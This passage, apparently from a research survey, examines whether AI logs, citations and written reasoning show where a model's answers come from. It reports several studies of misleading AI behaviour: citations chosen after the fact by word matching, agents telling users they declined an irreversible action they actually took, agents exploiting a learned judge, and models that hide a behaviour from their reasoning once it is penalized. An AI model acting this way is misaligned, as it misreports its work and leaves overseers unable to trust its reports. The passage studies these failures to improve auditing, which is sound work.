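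The FactScore results are harder to interpret. With lookups blocked, Co-LMLM scored 18.7, well above the ordinary model's 10.0, and the smaller version scored 18.0 against 10.4. The most likely explanation is that the blocked model makes safer claims. FactScore measures the share of claims that are right, so a model scores higher by writing "she was an American writer" than by giving a wrong date of birth. But the model may also have learned more about people than the ordinary one did. Sorting the claims by type would help decide between these explanations.

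#### Is blocking the marker a strong enough test?

The test probably can't show that the weights don't contain a fact. It measures what the model writes when it can't start a lookup. In training, a marked fact always followed a lookup, so the model may be bad at expressing what it knows without one. A score of 13.5 is therefore a lower limit on what someone could get out of the weights with more effort. A stronger test would briefly retrain the model to answer without lookups, using one set of facts, and then ask about others. If its scores on the others rose sharply, that would show the weights already contained those facts.

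Two other results support the designers' view. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors, the masked model stayed bad at predicting the returned values, while an ordinary model quickly learned them. Both groups also deleted the database entries for 5% of the invented authors, after which a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those authors. However, the training facts came from a short, tidy set of questions and answers, whereas a real fact may appear on thousands of web pages in many wordings.

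Co-LMLM can also draw on its weights while lookups are available. In 12 of the 45 PopQA errors, it never looked up the fact it needed. When it starts a lookup but finds no snippet similar enough, it writes from its weights instead, which Zhao and colleagues criticize ordinary retrieval systems for doing. A useful log would record failed lookups as well as successful ones.

### KARLA and Mixture-of-Memories

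Masked pretraining requires training a new model from scratch. Two designs from 2026 instead start from an existing model, which has already memorized a lot.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, a knowledge base of about 109 million facts. A query consists of a token for the relation, such as "birthPlace", and the subject in plain text. The model can choose only from 99 relations, so it can't invent one. In a version that wrote relations freely, up to 11% of the queries named a relation that didn't exist.

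KARLA does not try to remove facts from the model's weights. When every lookup was made to fail, the largest model's PopQA score fell from 80.6 to 27.2, nearly the same as the original Qwen3 model's 27.3. Crespin and colleagues made 10% of lookups fail during training so that the model would learn to rely on its weights when a lookup failed. Each failure leaves a marker in the text, so an auditor can see that the next statement has no support from the knowledge base.

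They also ran an intervention test in which they gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. KARLA gave the altered answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions without any retraining. The comparison model, which received the altered facts in its context, did so for 87.3%. The gap was widest for the most popular entities (95.6% against 77.8%), for which the weights presumably hold the strongest competing answer. This is better evidence that the model uses what it looks up than a drop in score when lookups stop, because the answer follows the returned value even when that value is false. It also suggests that a lookup record can largely reflect where answers came from even if the weights still store facts, provided the lookup succeeds.

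A log of KARLA's queries would still omit an important input. Before the model starts writing, software inserts a short description of each entity the prompt mentions. Without these descriptions, the largest model's FactScore fell from 57.3 to 38.7. Crespin and colleagues think the model needs them to plan its lookups, though it may also take facts from them directly. The descriptions are readable and would be easy to add to the log.

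The system in *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) stores less of its knowledge in readable form. It combines a frozen language model with two small neural networks trained to imitate the effect of retrieval from Wikipedia. A router, another small network, sets the weight of each of the three for every token. These weights show which component contributed, but not which fact. Only a fourth component, the explicit memory, stores readable questions and answers with their sources.

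The explicit memory works outside the router because the router had learned to give it little weight. Lu and colleagues first made it the router's fourth source, but it was empty or nearly empty while the router trained, so giving it weight rarely helped. The router still gave it little weight after they filled it. Used that way, the memory raised scores on three benchmarks by about one point, compared with about eight points when a separate gate decided whether to use it. Optimization pressure had moved the system away from the memory that people can read. Some of that pressure was deliberate, since the training objective included a penalty for using the explicit memory. Removing that penalty helped more than any other change they tried.

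When the gate accepts a stored answer, the system gives it a weight of 0.8, so no other token can score higher. A system that always picks the most probable token therefore copies the stored answer exactly, which guarantees that the logged entry supplied the text. The decision to accept an answer depends partly on the probability that the other components assign to it, so unreadable knowledge still influences when the readable store is used. Lu and colleagues wrote 200 new facts into each model's store, and the system then answered at least 99.5% of the questions about them correctly. The test was fairly easy because they asked the questions in the same words they had used to store them.

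| Design | Request | What comes back | Knowledge outside the readable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory model | Readable entity and relation | Readable value | General knowledge and missed facts |
| Co-LMLM | Hidden state | Readable snippet | General knowledge and missed facts |
| KARLA | Readable subject and relation | Readable value and description | Everything the original model learned |
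| Mixture-of-Memories | The user's question, encoded as vectors | Readable answer | The original model and two neural memories |

### Limits of the approach

The models with masked facts have fewer than 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models memorize more from each mention of a fact, so they may also memorize more from the mentions that annotators miss. These experiments don't show how much a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would still memorize despite the masking.

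The evidence also comes mostly from encyclopedic facts with short answers, such as names and dates. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate knowledge that doesn't fit the entity-relation-value format. Co-LMLM's snippets are more flexible, but they can't easily hold the reasons for a legal ruling or the way two drugs interact in a particular patient. Agents often need such knowledge to do their work. The experiments also tested text completion and question answering, not agents carrying out long tasks.

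Co-LMLM is designed to keep some knowledge in its weights. The instructions for annotating its training text say to mark facts that someone might search for and to skip what any educated adult knows, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. Word meanings, grammar and ordinary inferences also stay in the weights, since the model couldn't write or even form a query without them. Co-LMLM is therefore working as designed if it answers "Paris" with an empty log. An auditor would need to know which kinds of facts the annotation skipped, and the lightweight model that annotated billions of tokens was somewhat inconsistent about this.

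Hidden queries also cause a problem when developers train the model further, for conversation or other tasks. The index stores vectors taken from the model's own hidden states, so once the model changes, its queries may no longer match the index. Feldman and colleagues leave this to future work. A database that takes written queries should be easier to keep using, because the words "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" mean the same thing after the weights change.

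## Whether citations name the sources a model used

Unlike the models with masked facts, an ordinary assistant usually already has many of the facts it retrieves in its weights. Software writes the retrieval trace, which lists the passages that reached the model, but the model generates the citations as it does any other text.

Developers usually check citations for correctness, often with a separate classifier that tests whether the cited passage implies the sentence. A post-rationalized citation can pass this check, like the encyclopedia article in the train example. Wallat and colleagues suspect that models sometimes pick such citations by matching words. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training might even cite a document that is only about Berlin's nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin".

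### Planting a model's own words

If a model chooses citations by matching words, it should cite an unrelated document after words from its answer are copied into that document. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. For each question from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages and recorded its answer. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to another document and ran the question again.

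When Wallat and colleagues planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% when they planted it in documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when they planted it in documents it had cited for some other statement. They conclude that post-rationalization is probably common, but they didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

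Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and tested smaller models. Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and appends them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
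3. The model answers again. Software finds the sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

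They define the attributable rate as the part of the effect that the planted words caused:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

In the main version of the test, the altered passage is one that the retriever returned but the original answer didn't cite for that sentence. The subtracted term is then zero by construction, because removing the four words restores the original context and the model, which always picks the most probable token, repeats its original answer. For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the term, and it was only 17 of 7,625 cases.

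The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planted words is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages for having a citation, and the rate with planted words is 79% to 90%. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such documents has no matching control, so it is unclear how much of it the planted phrase caused.

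The table shows the attributable rates in the main version. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are search agents trained from it.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

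On the three datasets that use Wikipedia passages, about 13% of the base model's citations moved to the altered passage. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and leads to longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains it. A rate measured on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model cites in general.

The 14.0% on Natural Questions is also far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar documents. They counted only runs in which the planted phrase appeared again in the new answer. This raises the rate, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. If the phrase reappeared in 60% of answers, counting only those answers would raise the 14% to at most 23%. The two studies also used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the phrase.

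### Agents trained for correct answers

The three agents learned to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning. Their rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, though R-Search also earned rewards for intermediate steps. If this training also taught them to cite the passages they use, their rates should be lower than the base model's. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch were close to the base model's, and chance could explain the differences. R-Search's rate was higher than the base model's on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was three points.

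The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But a seven-point fall on Natural Questions would have halved the rate, and a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. On RAGTruth, the rate could not have fallen by seven points because the base rate is 2.9%.

The result makes sense because an agent gets the same reward for a right answer even if its citation is wrong. In the digit experiment, the choice of pixel conveyed the answer to the predictor, so training encouraged using that choice as a code. But a citation written after the answer can't make that answer more accurate, so training for correct answers puts little direct pressure on citations in either direction. The agents mostly keep citing as the base model did.

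Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search as they normally would. This made the comparison fair, but agents that choose their own searches might cite differently. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two models' rates cover somewhat different questions. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same data by another method, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general.

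### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan describe a citation that follows the planted words as post-rationalization. But in the Ledger example, the citation's move shows only that matching words influenced which passage was cited, not that the name came from the model's weights. The model may have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article both times and then cited the passage with the closest wording. The second citation would then be unfaithful, even though the answer came from the context.

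A citation that doesn't change is equally weak evidence of whether the model used the cited source. A model that answers from memory and then looks for the passage that best supports its answer would keep citing the Ledger article and pass the test. The rates in the table therefore aren't estimates of how often models answer from memory, and the true share could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a less troubling explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and with the planted words, the cartoon summary does contain part of the answer. Those words may have helped produce the new sentence. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this applies. They always added the words at the end of a passage, so the effect may partly reflect a preference for text in that position.

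Researchers could settle part of this with a second intervention, changing the name in the Ledger article to that of another actor. If the answer changes, the model used the article, regardless of what it cited. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relied on its weights.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to the training of search agents, with a penalty whenever a citation follows planted words. This would take little compute, since it doesn't need a judge model. But an agent could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage, without becoming more likely to cite the sources it used. Developers would have to check the result with a test that wasn't part of training.

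### Inside one model's decision to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what leads a model to cite a source. They gave it each question twice, once with a document in the context that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. Right after the answer, the model either opens a citation with a bracket or ends the sentence with a period. They measured the difference between the model's scores for these two tokens.

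They then used activation patching, which copies the activity of one component from one run into the other. If the copied part matters, the score difference moves toward its value in the run it came from:

effect = (difference after patching − difference with the unrelated document) / (difference with the supporting document − difference with the unrelated document)

An effect of 0 means that the copied activity changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the model's preference for citing.

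In the most informative result, swapping the internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The question is identical in both runs, so the activity at that word must carry information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret it as a mark that the same name has already appeared. If they are right, the model cites largely because a name in the question matches a name in the document. This would fit the Ledger example, where the planted words included the actor's name.

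Citing also seems partly separate from answering. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers barely changed. Weakening a set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. The model's internal activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether a citation followed. One would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had just read the answer there.

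The separation isn't complete, however. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, amplifying the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. These components apparently do more than produce citations. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with producing citations.

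The choice of documents also limits the conclusion. The supporting document names Uganda and gives its capital, while the unrelated one does neither. A document that names Uganda but not its capital, such as one stating that Uganda borders Kenya, would separate the two. If the model cited it for "Kampala", that would be strong evidence that a matching name is enough for a citation. The main experiments also used one document at a time and a single model of modest size, so larger models or models trained specifically to cite may work differently.

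### Measuring use by deleting sources

An auditor can delete sources and see how the answer changes, instead of asking the model which ones it used. The log-probability drop defined earlier measures this effect for one source at a time. Testing every combination of sources isn't practical. *SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to attribute their statements to sentences in the context, notes that the number of combinations doubles with each added sentence.

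Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate the effects from a small random sample of combinations. Let v(i) be 1 if source i stays in the context and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of the original response given the sources that remain. ContextCite fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + ... + w(d)v(d)

and uses the weight w(i) as the score of source i. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to identify two that mattered.

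ContextCite can identify sources that a model used but didn't cite. In the train example, it should give a high score to the uncited forum post behind the recommendation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the method consistently identified text that an attacker had planted in the context. It also helps with fact-checking, because a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it don't support it.

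The method is much weaker at showing whether a fact came from the context or the weights. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this with AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507 with a small Qwen model. Across six models, deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667, and deleting the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751. A contrastive method that works on single tokens did clearly better. According to the paper, this is because deleting a passage removes the support for every possible answer at once, so the model never has to choose between them.

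Another reason is that the weights may also contain the fact, and deleting a passage doesn't remove it from them. The model may then give the same answer without the passage, even if it had originally taken the answer from there, and the score would be close to zero. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the model used the source, but a low one doesn't show that the model ignored it.

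Repeated facts in the context cause a similar problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests ContextCite and other methods on long documents that repeat a fact, and argues that evaluations that accept only one correct location are unreliable for such documents. Deletion also requires access to the model's probabilities and dozens of extra computations per answer. That is reasonable for investigating an incident, but checking every response this way would take a lot of computation.

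### Rewarding the written reasoning

Search agents also write out their reasoning between searches, and an auditor may be tempted to read it as an account of how they used each result. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, define three measures of how well the parts of such a transcript fit together:

- Think-search faithfulness is the share of search queries that follow from the reasoning just before them.
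- Information-think faithfulness is the share of reasoning steps that properly use the search results just before them.
- Think-answer faithfulness is the share of final answers that the last reasoning step supports.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the first two, and the third checks whether the answer's text appears in the reasoning. The table shows the results on HotpotQA. This version of Search-R1 was trained from a different Qwen model than the one Khan and Bhuyan tested.

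| Measure | Search-R1 | Search-R1 with format reward | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-search | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.808 |
| Information-think | 0.564 | 0.236 | 0.586 |
| Think-answer | 0.774 | 0.122 | 0.912 |
| Correct answers | 43.3% | 43.6% | 40.6% |

Search-R1's queries usually matched its reasoning, but the judge found that only 56% of its reasoning steps made proper use of the search results. The variant in the middle column was also rewarded for correctly formatted output. It answered about as many questions correctly as Search-R1, but its score for using retrieved information fell to 0.236. Xu and colleagues found in its transcripts that it often went from one set of results to the next query without discussing the results. It tended to keep searching until it reached the search limit and had to answer.

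This variant almost certainly used its search results, since comparable models that answered without searching got at most 24% of the questions right. The information reached the answer through the network's internal activity, and little of it appeared in the written reasoning. The search log was still complete, but an auditor relying on the reasoning to see which results mattered would have learned very little. It is less certain that the format reward itself caused the change, because this is a comparison of finished models and not a repeated experiment.

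Xu and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, supplements the reward for a correct answer with small rewards for information-think and think-answer faithfulness. Having a large judge model grade every training run would have been too slow, so they trained a smaller model to imitate one. The smaller model agreed with one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples. When only the information-think reward was added, the average information-think score across seven question sets rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Rewarding this kind of faithfulness apparently doesn't have to make an agent less accurate.

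The gain in faithfulness is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the small judge that supplied the reward also graded the trained agents, which may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. When Xu and colleagues applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the faithfulness score rose further, to 0.766, but the share of correct answers fell back to 43.3%. They interpret this as the agent exploiting the reward, but it could also be a real trade-off between the two goals. Grading with a judge that played no part in training would help distinguish these explanations.

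Even a perfect judge would compare only texts. An agent that already knows an answer can write a summary of the search results that agrees with it, and would get a high score even if the results did not affect its answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the measures are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A low score is still useful because it shows that the reasoning omits or misstates what the agent read. Rewarding reasoning that looks good is also risky. Research on reasoning models has found that penalizing a model for what it writes about a behavior can lead it to stop mentioning the behavior while continuing to do it.

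### Charging for each search

Agents trained only to answer correctly tend to search even when they don't need to. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from its weights. For those questions, the log lists searches that the agent didn't need, and an auditor can't tell from the log whether the results influenced the answers.

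Several groups have responded by making each search reduce the reward. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced OTC, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of tool calls. In one version, the factor for m calls is

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where the constant c sets how quickly the reward falls. If c is 4, a correct answer earns 1 without any calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.59 with three. OTC reduced tool calls by up to 68.3% with roughly the same accuracy. Its designers want models to develop their own reasoning and worry that agents offload too much of it to tools. For an auditor, the same change moves facts and calculations out of the log and into the network.

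#### Do the answers shift to memory?

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that they do. They trained a three-billion-parameter model and subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer each time it searched. The table compares this training method with three others. Both columns are averages over seven question sets, and the last column shows how often the agent was right when it answered without searching.

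| Training method | Correct answers | Correct when it didn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no charge | 38.1% | It almost always searched |
| Fixed charge per search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 45.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |

The agent with a fixed charge also skipped searches it needed. When it answered from its weights, it was wrong almost two-thirds of the time, and its overall accuracy fell by about five points. A second model, from the Llama family, lost 4.5 points. Even a small charge can therefore lead an agent to guess when it should look something up. The log is still a complete record of what the agent learned from outside, but it covers less of what the agent's answers contain.

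The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the pressure to the difficulty of each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it cut tool calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, while the paper found that OTC consistently lost accuracy. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes extra searches only for questions the model can answer on its own. IKEA, as *SAAS* (2026) describes it, rewards agents for using their own knowledge first and searching only when that isn't enough. These methods avoid some bad guesses, but they still aim to get the agent to answer from its weights whenever it can. This is the opposite of the approach in the previous section, which keeps facts out of the weights so that the model has to look them up.

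AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues' own method, makes the model's choice of whether to search visible. It first trains the model to answer both with and without searching, then separately trains it to decide whether it needs to search. In use, the model writes out its reasoning and a yes-or-no decision before it receives the instructions for answering. If it decides that it knows the answer, the instructions tell it to answer from its own knowledge. Otherwise, they allow it to search.

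The reasoning behind the decision may be no more faithful than the model's other written reasoning. But the decision itself determines which instructions the model gets, so a log of it shows whether the agent set out to answer from its weights. This is close to Wallat and colleagues' suggestion that a model answering from memory should cite itself. The entry could also warn readers, since the smaller Qwen agent was wrong in more than half of the cases where it relied on its own knowledge. If the agent decides to search, the entry is less informative, because the agent may still ignore the results and give the answer it already had.

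## Whether tool results drive an agent's answers

An agent can ignore the result of any tool call, such as a file read or a calculation, just as AdaSearch's agent can ignore what it finds. Several studies from 2026 test for this by changing a tool's result, or something between the result and the answer.

### The parts of a tool call

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, describe an agent that had to find the pH of water after someone adds a little sulfuric acid. The options were 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and used PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Its call to the simulator went roughly like this:

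1. The harness gave the model the question and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model wrote a structured request to run the simulator on an input file it had written earlier.
3. The harness parsed the request and ran the program.
4. The program produced a report of about 7,000 bytes and a much shorter second file with values the model had asked for.
5. The harness placed a list of the report's sections and their line numbers in the model's context, but not the report itself.
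6. The model read the list and wrote its next request, which opened the second file.

The harness can record the request, the program's output and the text it placed in the context, all without relying on the model. It needs to record the output and the delivered text separately, because in this case the report existed on disk but never reached the model. It can't record whether the model needed the call or what the returned text contributed to the answer.

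These entries also don't depend on the model's account of what it did. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then told the user they had declined to. In such cases, the log of calls shows that the agent took the action.

### Editing the steps before the answer

Some agents write a structured intermediate step, such as a checklist, before they answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such structures determine the answer. It used four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer, so every edit to the structure implies exactly one correct answer.

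In the grading task, for example, a model reads a student's chemistry answer, marks checklist items true or false, and gives the number of true items as the grade. In one case, Qwen3 8B marked seven items true and gave a 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, left the student's answer unchanged, and asked for the grade again. The model gave a 6, as it should.

Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer and C the fixed rule. Let m* be the edited structure and y* the answer the model gives after the edit. The study uses two measures:

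- F_ID is the share of cases in which y = C(m), so the original answer fits the original structure.
- F_Strong is the share in which y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*), so the answer fits both before and after the edit.

The gap between them is the share of cases in which the model looked consistent until someone changed the structure. The table averages results for the 12 models, which range from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

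| Task | Structure | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Checklist | 63% | 46% | 18 points |
| Fact-checking | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| Checking claims against tables | Database-style query | 29% | 22% | 7 points |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of the program's variables | 46% | 23% | 24 points |

The paper's own summary gives the three larger gaps as 18 to 23 points. The small gap for tables is misleading because the models' verdicts matched their own queries in only 29% of cases, so consistency had little room to fall. As a share of the cases that started out consistent, the loss was about 25% for tables, 28% for grading, 35% for fact-checking and 51% for program traces.

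Larger models didn't reliably do better. In grading, where the model has to add up the checklist, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. But on program traces, the largest model fell from 74% to 16%. It apparently ignored the edits, since a model that can work out the output from the code has little need for the trace.

#### Letting a tool compute the answer

Somov and colleagues then moved the fixed rule into a tool. The model still writes the checklist, but it has to pass it to the tool, whose output counts as the model's answer. They tested eight models, and most gaps fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on grading, which kept gaps of 26 and 18 points. The starting gaps quoted for this experiment don't always match the main results (63 points instead of 41 for Qwen3 8B on fact-checking), so I would put more weight on the small final gaps than on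 the size of the drop.

Much of this improvement follows from the experiment's design. The tool applies the rule without error, and the model is prompted to copy the structure in its context, so it can fail only by passing on something else. The experiment does usefully show that models rarely alter an edited structure while copying it, but this is a much easier test than the original one.

It also can't settle what caused the original gap, because the tool removes both possible causes at once. The paper concludes that models mostly had trouble applying the rule, yet it describes the failures on program traces as active bypass of the trace. Bypass probably explains at least part of the fact-checking gap. Prompting Qwen3 32B to trust the checklist over its own knowledge raised its F_Strong from 50% to 76%, which would be hard to explain if the model couldn't apply the rule.

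Forcing answers through the structure also made them less accurate. On average, models got 82% of the fact-checks right without a checklist (leaving out the largest model), 59% with one, and 50% when the tool computed the verdict from it. The tool also lowered accuracy on tables from 49% to 28% and on program traces from 40% to 30%. Malformed tool calls may explain some of the drop, but models had evidently reached many right answers despite writing wrong structures.

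Even a perfect score with the tool wouldn't show that the checklist reflects the input. A model could reach a verdict first, then fill in the checklist to match, and the tool would return that verdict.

#### Training models to follow the edits

Somov and colleagues also used pairs of responses to edited structures to train two models to prefer the response that followed the edit over the one that kept the old answer. For Qwen3 8B, F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on grading and from 30% to 37% on program traces. Llama 3.1 8B mostly gained little.

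The fact-checking result is more worrying for auditors. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its F_ID from 72% to 93%, but its F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. Training meant to make the model follow edits made it more accurate and more consistent with its own checklists, but no more responsive to changes in them. An auditor who only compared verdicts with checklists would have seen a large improvement.

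### Corrupting what the tool returns

In most agents, a tool's output goes back to the model, which can repeat it in the final answer, combine it with other information or disregard it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered tool results and checked whether 14 models carried the false content into their answers. The adoption rate is the share of answers that contain the false content. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

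| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent that summarizes documents | Replaced a main claim with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Scaled the result by up to a factor of two, often with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the code executor, one model adopted 4.9% of the false results and another adopted 60.4%. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half. Models were less likely to adopt absurd search results, but they still repeated substitutions like "11" for the name of the German chancellor 12.6% of the time.

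This is a serious weakness for users, but it partly helps auditors, because an agent that relies on its tools has a more informative log. If an agent repeats a false value from a logged result, and wouldn't otherwise have given that value, the result very likely caused the answer. The override rate matters most here, because a log is most likely to mislead when the model already knew the answer, as with the encyclopedia article in the train example. Changing the search results changed the answer in more than half of those cases, but in the rest the log lists a search that may have made no difference.

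Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user of the conflict. Yet when two Qwen models adopted false code results, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%.

Six models adopted false calculations 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. The models also had different tools available in the two conditions, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a log that records the text but not whether it came from a tool or the user would omit something that can affect the answer.

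#### Stronger models and better judgment

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a small neural network that predicts a research paper's field from a citation graph. Agents using a seven-billion-parameter model matched the network's answers 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, compared with about 60% for those using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For papers whose neighbors in the graph mostly belong to the same field, an agent that looked up the neighbors' fields was right 81% of the time, while the one that deferred to the network was right 71%. The prompt encouraged tool use, so the result is better evidence of what agents do with a prediction than of when they ask for one.

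Here the log almost completely explains the agent's answers, and the agent adds almost nothing. An agent with better judgment would sometimes reject a tool result, and its log would then not be enough to explain what it did.

Attempts to teach such judgment have had modest effects so far. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Yang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers whether the search results were true or false. Adoption fell by 2.5 points in one model and rose by about one and 2.5 points in two others, so the training had no consistent effect on how often the models adopted the logged results.

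### Skipped calls, ignored results and unnecessary searches

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for the opposite failures. It has 750 tasks that require a tool, in fields such as medicine and law, and each tool result contradicts what a model has probably memorized. Another 250 tasks need no tool. The harness first lets the model decide whether to call a tool, then inserts the result and prompts it to answer without further calls. This separates failures to call a tool from failures to use its result.

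The best of the 19 models, Grok 4.3, called a tool and used its result properly in 86% of the tasks that required one. Nearly every model failed most often by skipping the call, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks. No model invented details that weren't in the result in more than 2.4% of tasks. Most models ignored results in fewer than 6% of tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30%, or about 38% of the tasks in which it made a call. It also called a tool in 98% of the tasks that didn't need one.

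A skipped tool call is easy to find in a log if the auditor knows the task required one. An ignored result is harder to find because the log entry looks the same whether or not the model used the result. The auditor has to compare the result with the answer, which reveals an ignored result only if the two differ. Soni made sure that ignoring a result would lead to a different answer by choosing values that a model wouldn't guess.

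Agents also often make unnecessary tool calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 1,482 calls by Llama 3.3 70B on 750 easy tasks. For each of six models, they then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. The classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

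The researchers used the classifier to reduce the number of calls, but a harness could also log the classifier's estimate beside each call. If an entry read "the model could probably answer this alone", an auditor would know that the search may not have affected the answer. The estimate would still be a prediction, and the override rates show that a model may follow a tool even when it could have answered correctly without it.

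### Tracing a wrong answer

The agent in the pH example answered 2.750, which was wrong. The simulator's report gave the pH as 2.751, but the agent never opened it. Its own second file gave 2.75065, and the agent cut off the last digits instead of rounding. Zhang and colleagues could reconstruct this because PHREEQC is deterministic, so running the same input again gives the same output. They reran 11,007 simulator calls from the agents' logs and asked three things about each question with a numeric answer:

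- **Build:** did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- **Exposure:** if so, did that value appear in text that reached the agent?
- **Closure:** if the agent saw the value, did it choose the matching answer?

If p, s and c are the three rates, accuracy is p × s × c plus the share of questions the agent got right without the correct value in view. No person or judge model has to interpret the log. As a check, the researchers read 58 runs themselves and agreed with the automatic labels for 52 of them.

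The table shows GPT-5.2's results for four ways of delivering the report. Accuracy covers all 158 test questions, and the three rates cover the 137 numeric ones.

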